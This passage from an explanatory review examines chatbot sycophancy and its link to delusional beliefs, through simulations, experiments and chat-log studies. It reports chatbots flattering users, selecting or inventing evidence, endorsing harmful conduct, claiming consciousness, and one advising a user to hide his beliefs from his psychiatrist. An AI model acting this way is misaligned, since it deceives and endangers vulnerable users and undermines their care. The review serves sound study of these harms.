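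Nielsen and Osler accept that it may matter that chatbots reply, which the older technology did not. They suggest that long exchanges with an agreeable chatbot could cause "existential drift", in which a person still feels in touch with a shared reality while retreating into a private one. This can happen without psychosis or even a delusion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly describes users whose "spiritual awakening" experiences are destabilising but do not count as mental illness.

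The term "AI-induced psychosis" asserts a disputed cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing, not a diagnosis, and concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Sarma and his colleagues prefer "associated" for the same reason. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" because their logs contain beliefs, not diagnoses. Even "delusions" may be too strong for Brooks, whose therapist did not consider him clinically delusional.

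## Can an agreeable chatbot raise confidence without improving the evidence?

Researchers can test the effects of an agreeable chatbot by simulating conversations or by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots that agree more or less. Nobody can rerun Allan Brooks's three weeks with a less agreeable chatbot to see whether he would still have believed in his theory. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and found that an agreeable chatbot could still make her almost certain of something false.

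### A simulated conversation

The simulated user wants to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but she starts undecided, with 50% confidence that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which the program picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
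2. The chatbot receives two new pieces of data, such as the day's headlines. If vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety. If they are dangerous, the chance is 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. If the reply is impartial, it truthfully reports one of the two at random. If the reply is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes up a headline if neither fits.
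4. The user updates her belief with Bayes's rule. She knows how likely each kind of headline is, but she assumes that every reply is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

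The arithmetic is simple because every reply moves her odds by the same factor. A headline suggesting danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A headline suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. Since she starts at even odds, only the surplus of one kind over the other matters:

odds of danger = 1.5^(danger headlines − safety headlines)

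A surplus of one takes her from 50% to 60%, a surplus of three to 77%, and a surplus of six to 92%. Eleven leaves her just short of the threshold, at 98.9%. With twelve, she is 99.2% sure, which is odds of about 130 to 1.

An impartial chatbot has a (2/3)^12 chance, or about 0.8%, of producing such a surplus on the wrong side, even if the conversation never ends. If every reply is sycophantic, the replies contain no information about vaccines, so half of all users spiral and the other half become certain of the truth. After one reply that agrees with her, the user is 60% sure and has a 60% chance of stating the same opinion again, which brings more agreement. Under Chandra and colleagues' rules, about 74% of users end up certain of whatever they said first. A user can still change her mind early on, so the first opinion does not always decide the outcome, contrary to what Chandra and colleagues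 say.

Invented headlines can mislead people without flattering them. To separate the effects of invention and flattery, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up headlines at random, whatever the user had said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but the sycophantic one caused more at every setting above zero. The difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's reply.

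### Truthful chatbots and suspicious users

Preventing the chatbot from inventing anything reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In another version of the simulation, the chatbot could only choose between the two real headlines when giving a sycophantic reply. At least one of them suggests danger 64% of the time, so a user who says that vaccines are dangerous hears support for her view in 64% of sycophantic replies, compared with 40% of replies from an impartial chatbot.

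If every reply is truthful but selective, then once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, the next reply is more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it. About 15% of users would eventually spiral if the conversation had no time limit, compared with half when the chatbot can lie. Restricting the chatbot to true statements protects users less when it has more facts to choose from. With ten headlines, at least one would suggest danger 99% of the time, so the chatbot would hardly ever need to lie.

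The researchers also simulated a user who suspects flattery. She starts by considering every level of sycophancy equally likely, then uses the pattern of replies to estimate both how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether vaccines are safe. She spirals much less often than a user who doesn't suspect flattery. But when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals more often than with an impartial chatbot. The difference is statistically significant, though with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a small difference would be. Beyond about 60%, her risk falls because the flattery becomes obvious and she stops trusting the replies.

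A sycophantic chatbot that selects true facts misleads this suspicious user more often than one that lies, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery. Some research with real people is consistent with this. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people often notice heavy flattery, but many found an AI more authentic when it subtly shifted its position toward theirs. Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept believing for a time.

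### What the model leaves out

The first user is "ideal" only in that she calculates correctly from her assumptions. She treats each reply as independent evidence, but a real chatbot may make the same point in many different ways, and a careful listener would count it only once. The suspicious user allows for flattery but still counts repeated points as new evidence.

The starting point of 50% also matters. Someone who gave the false idea a 1% chance would need 23 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%. She would also state the false opinion only about once in a hundred rounds at first, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm the true one. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone becomes certain about an open question than how they come to consider an outlandish idea at all. It also doesn't cover theories that the user and chatbot invent as they go along,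 as Brooks and ChatGPT did.

The user in the model also hears from no one but the chatbot. The expert in the amateur mathematician's example would reject 96% of faulty proofs and 20% of sound ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a proof is faulty by 4.8, which would cancel nearly four of the chatbot's supportive replies. The model also omits pride, fear and lack of sleep. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how beliefs form, and that reported cases often involve other problems, such as withdrawal from friends.

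A realistic level of sycophancy is also hard to estimate. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% from SycEval, a test of chatbots on questions about mathematics and medicine. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) gives the overall figure as 58%, but this includes cases in which the user was right and the chatbot corrected itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that chatbots abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models, which affirmed a falsehood the user kept repeating in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending on the model. Chatbots therefore seem to agree outright with plain falsehoods less often than the estimate of 50% to 70% suggests, but they can still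 be selective about the truths they mention.

### A number puzzle with a biased helper

Batista and Griffiths studied that kind of selection, first with mathematics and then with people. In their model, a user tells the chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her examples of what she would see if it were true. She mistakes these for a fair sample. Averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, because the examples contain no new information. But each user becomes increasingly certain of one hypothesis. If the initial evidence makes a wrong idea seem 70% likely, about 70% of users will end up nearly certain of it. With fair samples, almost all users would eventually find the truth.

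To test this, the researchers recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

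| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot affected people much as it did when researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Every sequence could fit the true rule and still mislead. If someone wrongly guesses that the rule is "goes up by two," seeing 8, 10, 12 won't expose the mistake, because the sequence fits both the guess and the true rule.

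The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points on average, though. Most of the contrast in the table comes from people in the other groups becoming less sure, often rightly, because they had seen sequences that ruled out their guesses. The main harm from the default chatbot was that people missed the evidence against their ideas.

Some of the comparisons are also weak. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between confirming and contradicting sequences, and the difference between the default chatbot and contradicting sequences was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.043). The study had no group that did the puzzle without a chatbot. More people left before the final confidence rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the large gap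 in discovery rates between the random and default groups.

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions about sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. The experiment wasn't designed to compare praise with the selection of examples, but it suggests that selection can mislead people without flattery.

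### Political opinions and personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that compared chatbots that differed in how much they agreed with users. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

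The effects were small. According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Talking to GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

The third experiment tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Chatbots agreed or disagreed with participants, and only some gave supporting facts. Attitudes became more extreme with the agreeing chatbot than with the disagreeing one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit both the truthful sycophant in the simulation and the number puzzle. People also rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased,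 which suggests that many had not noticed that the facts were selected.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels between people. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When users described harmful conduct, such as deceit or illegal acts, the models endorsed it 47% of the time (Stanford University, 2026).

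The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment from their 2025 preprint, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or matched the human consensus, which, according to Iyer, was that they were in the wrong. In another, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, those who received affirming replies considered themselves more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship.

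The affirming chatbot had only one side's account of each real conflict, so it could hardly have given people good grounds for feeling more justified. But every participant received advice, so the experiments don't show how either group would have felt without it. The difference between the groups could have come partly from the other chatbot making people doubt themselves.

### When agreeable advice reduced differences

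The strongest evidence against a general spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten tasks from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided with no chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Each person did some tasks under each condition, in random order.

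The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them without a chatbot. If they had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, they should have ended up further apart. Of the 249 experts the researchers had surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would grow.

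For the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations it gave supported the person's leaning, and the gap stayed about the same as with no chatbot. The added sycophancy therefore only cancelled the useful effect of the advice. The ordinary chatbot gave people facts and opposing arguments they might not have thought of, and the gap shrank more when it gave more of them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect some flattery and allow for it, as the suspicious user in the simulation does. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which supports this explanation.

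Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made them slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations), so some of this confidence was justified. We can't check this for questions with no correct answer, such as how much to give a stranger.

The result is hard to extend to the cases in the previous section. Participants chatted for no more than four minutes per task about problems researchers had chosen, and had little reason to expect the answers to change their lives, whereas Brooks spent weeks on a theory he expected to change the world. A rare reaction also may not show up in an average. If one user in several thousand were prone to spiral, an experiment with 1,510 people would probably miss it, even with much longer conversations.

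The experiments agree more than their titles suggest. In short conversations, ordinary chatbots did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme, and they brought people's decisions closer together. Chatbots told to validate users made attitudes slightly more extreme in one set of experiments and removed the benefit of advice in the other. The default chatbot did worst in the number puzzle, where people's only information was the examples it chose.

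### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also make people less confident in false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

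*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the results held after they fixed these problems. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the abstract still gives a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

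Related experiments also found that talking to a chatbot can reduce false beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud were less confident in them after talking to a fact-checking chatbot than after an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Rand reports a similar result with 1,224 people in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect remained under most of the changes. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that such conversations can also work on conspiracy theories that have only just appeared.

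These chatbots were instructed to argue against what the person believed. A sycophantic chatbot adjusts its evidence to fit the user's latest opinion, so a small lean can grow. A debunking chatbot prevents that feedback by arguing for the same side whatever the user says. But it presents only that side, and its persuasiveness might explain the drop in belief whether or not its evidence is good.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In total, 3,996 people each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how belief changed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

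| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive for the theories as against them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% in a single conversation. A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected the false claims, lowered that confidence to 10%. On average, such corrections left people slightly less convinced than they had been at the start. However, these beliefs were new, and the corrections came within minutes.

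People were less likely to believe the theories when the chatbot had to be accurate. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and sometimes it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the conversations where it did promote the theory, it was still about 64% as persuasive as before, partly because it chose suggestive facts and left out their context, as the truthful sycophant does in the simulation. GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

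The evidence a chatbot presents matters a great deal because people have little chance to check it during the conversation. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of five). People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade, which is consistent with the greater caution that Conlon and Schwardmann suggest.

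### Has anyone measured the feeling of insight?

None of the experiments above measured whether an idea had suddenly seemed true, and confidence can rise without that feeling. The simulated user, for example, reaches 99% confidence through a series of replies that each contribute equally.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 44.5% of people feel more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% feel less certain. Some of those who feel more certain may have learned something that justified it, and the figures don't show how many had an aha moment. The essay *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) proposes future research using neuroscience tools to look for signs in a chatbot's reply that come just before a person's insight.

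No published study appears to have measured feelings of insight about false or grandiose ideas during chatbot use. The closest is *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), a trial of a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup. It randomly assigned 254 adults to a single session with the chatbot, usually lasting about 20 minutes, or to a survey alone. Chatbot users were about 44 percentage points more likely than the survey-only group to report "a sudden insight or 'aha moment'" during the session.

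The trial shows that many people will report an aha moment after a short conversation with a chatbot, but the conversation encouraged them to. The chatbot was instructed to find a belief that was holding the person back, question it, and then help them put into words what they had "learned or realized today". Someone who has just done this will find it easy to say yes when asked if they had an insight. The control group only filled in a survey, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot produced more insights than a friend or a diary would have. The yes-or-no question also didn't measure how strong the feeling was.

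This chatbot was also far from sycophantic, since its developers built it to challenge people's beliefs. After a week, its users' distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points, compared with 3.7 in the control group. Reports of insight statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect, although people who were already recovering may have been more likely to report an insight.

The insights may have been helpful without being true. One participant concluded that they had been wrongly blaming themselves: "I was failed by someone I trusted". That may be right, but the chatbot had only the participant's account of the relationship, and the researchers had no way to check it.

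## What keeps a new belief in place?

People can become confident of something in minutes and lose that confidence just as fast. This happened when chatbots promoted conspiracy theories to people and then corrected the false claims. Lock-in is the process by which a new belief outlasts the experience that produced it and resists revision. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers would have to measure a belief soon after the experience and again much later, and test how people respond to good evidence against it.

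The surveys and cases described so far rarely meet both conditions. People in the ceremony survey remained further from physicalism after six months, but nobody had tried to argue them out of their new views. Allan Brooks did meet strong evidence against his theory, but he then gave the theory up, after about three weeks.

Overconfidence alone makes a new belief more resistant to counterevidence. In the earlier numerical example, a woman gave too much weight to a vision of a conscious universe and ended up with an estimate of 0.9 and a precision of 10. Suppose she later hears an argument that the universe has no mind, which counts as evidence at 0 with a precision of 1. Her estimate falls only to 0.82. If her prior had loosened but she had given the vision its proper weight, her estimate would have been 0.5 with a precision of 2, and the same argument would have lowered it to 0.33. Other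 processes could keep her overconfident or stop the argument from counting at all.

### Memory for insights

People tend to remember a solution better if it came with an aha. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* reviews experiments that found this with magic tricks and Mooney images, black-and-white pictures that look like blotches until the viewer recognises what they show. One explanation is that the aha is a sign of restructuring, in which the person sees the problem differently and understands it more deeply. These findings concern correct solutions, so the effect may not hold for false insights.

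People also learn an answer differently when they work it out than when someone tells them. In *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*, Kizilirmak, Galvao Gomes da Silva and colleagues (2015) found that this difference and the aha were each independently linked to later memory. If the same is true of ideas from a chatbot, a person could remember a theory well even though the chatbot supplied it, as long as they had an aha when they read it.

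Researchers can't make people have an insight on demand, but they can control which participants have something to discover. *The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels* describes an experiment in which participants sketched either incomplete or complete patterns of dots and saw the complete images five seconds later. Those who sketched the incomplete patterns remembered the images better. This is stronger evidence that insight improves memory than a correlation with self-reported insights, although incomplete patterns may also hold people's attention for longer, which could explain the result.

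People can vividly remember theories they have abandoned. There is much less evidence that an aha makes an idea harder to give up than that it makes an idea easier to remember. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, participants solved problems, saw the correct solutions and then marked whether their own had matched. They sometimes marked a wrong solution as right. Their aha ratings for these solutions averaged 3.29, compared with 2.44 for the wrong solutions they marked as wrong.

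The aha feeling may have made people reluctant to accept the correction. But some of the solutions they defended may have been nearly right, which could explain both the stronger aha and why they rejected the correction. Participants also had to judge their answers straight away, so the result does not show whether they would still have defended those answers the next day.

### Canalization

In developmental biology, canalization is an organism's tendency to keep developing along a particular course despite disturbances. *Does Psychedelic Therapy Have a Transdiagnostic Action and Prophylactic Potential?* describes mental illness as a harmful canalization of thought and behaviour. It argues that psychedelics can counter this by increasing plasticity, the ability to change or be shaped by surrounding conditions.

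Robin Carhart-Harris, who helped develop REBUS, and his colleagues have built a broader theory on this idea. According to *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy*, they propose that repeated experience entrenches patterns of belief, feeling and behaviour, which then reinforce themselves and resist updating. *Chronic pain as an emergent property of a complex system* explains that, in this theory, how deeply these patterns are entrenched largely determines how severe an illness is, how well it responds to treatment and how easily it returns.

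Researchers often picture the mind's state as a ball rolling over a landscape, with habitual patterns as valleys. *Neural Geometrodynamics, Complexity, and Plasticity* describes how a traumatic event can deepen one valley until the brain becomes "stuck in a rut". A psychedelic temporarily flattens the landscape, so the ball can leave. If plasticity then deepens the valley where the ball settles next, the person may end up as inflexible as before, but about a different belief. Pollak and colleagues point out that plasticity does not guarantee a good outcome, and cite McGovern and colleagues' theory to explain how treatments that increase plasticity could sometimes harden harmful beliefs.

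Carhart-Harris and colleagues developed the theory to explain existing illness and why psychedelics might relieve it. There is little direct evidence that it also explains how a revelation becomes fixed. Timmermann and colleagues reported signs that some beliefs became more fixed after ceremonies, but the rise in fatalism had disappeared by six months, so a belief that changes during a flexible period does not always become fixed.

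Researchers could test the canalization theory by giving people psilocybin or a placebo, then offering them arguments against their new beliefs at different times. If the theory is right, the psilocybin group should be unusually easy to persuade at first and unusually hard to persuade later. Nobody has shown that a long chatbot conversation causes a similar period of flexibility. Pollak and colleagues think such a period may occur when events have begun to feel full of hidden meaning but the person has not yet settled on an explanation. They suggest that this could be a good time for treatment.

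### Making an invisible partner feel real

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studies how gods and other unseen beings come to feel real to people. She calls the process "kindling", a term from research on epilepsy, where repeated seizures make further seizures more likely. As Pollak and colleagues describe her work, members of charismatic Christian churches first experience God's voice as their own and come to hear it as external only after months of practice. People who practise tulpamancy imagine a companion, called a tulpa, and treat it as though it had a mind of its own, and after some months it begins to seem to have one.

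In both practices, the person at first has to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately. Pollak and colleagues therefore call language models "paracosm accelerators". A paracosm is an elaborate imaginary world with its own inhabitants and history. They add that the process is usually slower in religious communities, where other people might notice that someone is in trouble.

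The evidence for kindling comes from people who practise prayer or tulpamancy, and the idea that chatbots speed it up is still a hypothesis. Chatbots might even weaken the effect if the work of imagining a partner is what makes it feel real, because the chatbot does that work for the user. A chatbot can also seem less real when it forgets a name, changes its manner after an update or states that it is a program. All 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied wrote at some point as though the chatbot were sentient, but the logs aren't enough to tell whether practice had made it seem so.

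### Who influences whom

Once a conversation has become delusional, the user, the chatbot or both could be keeping it that way. Dohnány and colleagues proposed that the two reinforce each other, and simulated this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas. The two copies discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, each copy's paranoia increased the other's. But a language model playing a paranoid person may not react as a real person would.

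Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same feedback in the chat logs of the 19 people. They used a language model to label each of about 390,000 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. It found endorsements in 28.6% of the chatbots' messages, nearly twice the share among users' messages. The researchers then built a statistical model in which a delusional message from either side makes later ones more likely, through four pathways:

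- **Mirroring:** the user influences the chatbot.
- **Reinforcement:** the chatbot influences the user.
- **Entrenchment:** the user's messages influence the user's own later messages.
- **Self-consistency:** the chatbot's messages influence its own later messages.

In the model, each delusional message influences later messages, and this influence fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. If another delusional message arrives before the influence has faded, their influences add up. The table gives the influence in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message will endorse a delusion. The "after three turns" column is calculated from the two columns before it.

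| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | After three turns | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Entrenchment | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistency | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user had a very strong influence on the chatbot, but that influence halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started much weaker but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two by the third turn. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest, roughly tripling the odds of a delusional reply. When this influence was high, it also tended to stay high the longest, for about 17 of the chatbot's messages.

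A chatbot can keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier replies, as well as through sycophancy, which public discussion usually blames. Consistency can have this effect even when the user's latest message contains nothing delusional, likely because the earlier replies are part of the text the chatbot continues.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot affected the user by removing that influence from their model. The reduced model fitted the logs significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next ones even after accounting for what the user had already written. This supports the idea of a feedback loop but doesn't prove it, because something outside the logs could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a user who is becoming manic might keep returning to time travel for an hour. The chatbot's messages about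 time travel would then predict the user's, even if they didn't affect the user.

The labels may also exaggerate how long influence lasts. The labelling model used the three preceding messages as context for each label, so a plainly delusional message could have made the next one look delusional too. Human raters disagreed with about a third of the model's flags on user messages and a quarter of its flags on chatbot messages.

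Self-consistency and entrenchment have almost the same half-life, so the chatbot's larger average influence on itself has little to do with how long that influence lasts. Part of the difference probably arises because the chatbots wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as the users (59,822 against 27,677), so more influence could build up. The study measures half-lives in turns, not days, and examines what keeps a delusion going within a conversation. Its labels record what people wrote, not what they still believed after closing the app.

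### One conversation, five chatbots

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's own earlier replies help to sustain a delusion by giving different chatbots the same earlier replies from a 116-turn conversation. In that conversation, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant replied. By the end, GPT-5 Instant called itself Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

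The researchers gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, as if each model had written the chatbot's half. They then added a test message from Lee, such as one proposing to stop his psychiatric medication or one describing his reflection as a malevolent being. Raters who didn't know which model had replied scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and several safe ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

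| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk already 1.65 with no history; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
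| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns |

GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no conversation history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. When Lee then wondered whether he was unwell, it told him that the glitches in reality were real. Gemini advised him not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his "Awakening". Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the same conversation as a sign that Lee needed help, and both apologised for the earlier replies. Claude still sometimes accepted part of the delusion while trying to prevent harm, telling Lee, for example, "Our resonance is real."

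A conversation history that contains delusions can therefore make a chatbot's next reply worse, but it won't necessarily. This also limits how far the influence study's findings apply to chatbots in general, since at least ten of its 19 participants had mostly used GPT-4o.

The full history was both longer and more extreme in its later turns, so an equally long conversation about gardening would probably not have had the same effect. The full-history averages also appear to include three test messages that the researchers used only with that history, but risk still increased significantly for GPT-4o and Gemini on the 12 shared messages. Nearly every score came from a single reply to one fictional user, Lee, and nobody knows whether a real person in his position would have changed his mind after reading Claude's reply. Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, who worked on the study, have received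 research funding from OpenAI, which made one of the safest models and one of the riskiest.

### Carrying the belief into the next chat

Before products began to save notes between chats, starting a new chat removed the conversation history. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some later models can process more than a million tokens. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes delusions as distributed across a person and a chatbot that also affirms them. If so, part of a belief could persist in saved notes and old transcripts, and the person could later take it up again.

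The timing of reported harms offers weak evidence that memory across chats matters. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected from affected people and those close to them. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI introduced memory across chats in April, but that month it also acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. More people were also using chatbots by then, and the group began collecting reports in August, when events from the spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

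Some users tried to preserve a chatbot's personality between chats themselves instead of relying on the product's memory. One person in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted this message into many new chats and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior". Other participants devised rituals and coded messages to carry over "their" chatbot's memory and to check that they were still talking to it. They feared that the company would erase a conscious being. The belief gave these users a reason to preserve the text that helped sustain it.

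A conversation can also give someone reasons to ignore contrary evidence, as when ChatGPT explained to Brooks why security agencies had not answered him. Suppose an agency would answer a real discovery 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Silence then has a 20% chance if the discovery is real and a 95% chance if it isn't, so it should cut the odds that the discovery is real to about a fifth of what they were. But if ChatGPT persuades him that agencies also stay silent about real discoveries 95% of the time, silence is equally likely either way, and no number of unanswered letters would lower his confidence.

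### Spiral communities

Other people can keep a belief going after the chat ends. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks whose participants, estimated to number in the thousands, talk with chatbots about consciousness, recursion and spiritual awakening and treat the replies as revelations. Pollak and colleagues report that members share a vocabulary, symbols and a posting style, and increasingly validate one another.

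Someone who finds strangers posting chatbot messages like the ones they received may take this as independent confirmation. But the models were trained on much of the same writing, and Pollak and colleagues cite evidence that some drift toward these themes even when they talk only to each other. If chatbots would write about awakening whether or not any AI had awakened, finding more transcripts like the first adds little evidence that one has.

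The posts may also become training data for later models. Pollak and colleagues cite an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented it as a real disorder. Spiral writing could spread in a similar way, but there is no direct evidence yet that it has.

Validation from a group could plausibly help beliefs last, as could emotional synchrony at psychedelic ceremonies. To test this, researchers would need to follow group members over time and compare those who stay with those who leave. They would also need to separate harmful beliefs from harmless ones, since Pollak and colleagues note that such experiences can fall well short of illness and even be a positive part of someone's life.

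### How people got out

In the published accounts, doubt often began with something outside the conversation. Brooks told NPR that he began to lose his certainty when nobody answered his warnings, before Gemini's assessment ended it (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, Michigan Public, 2026). After giving up the belief, he felt ashamed and had suicidal thoughts.

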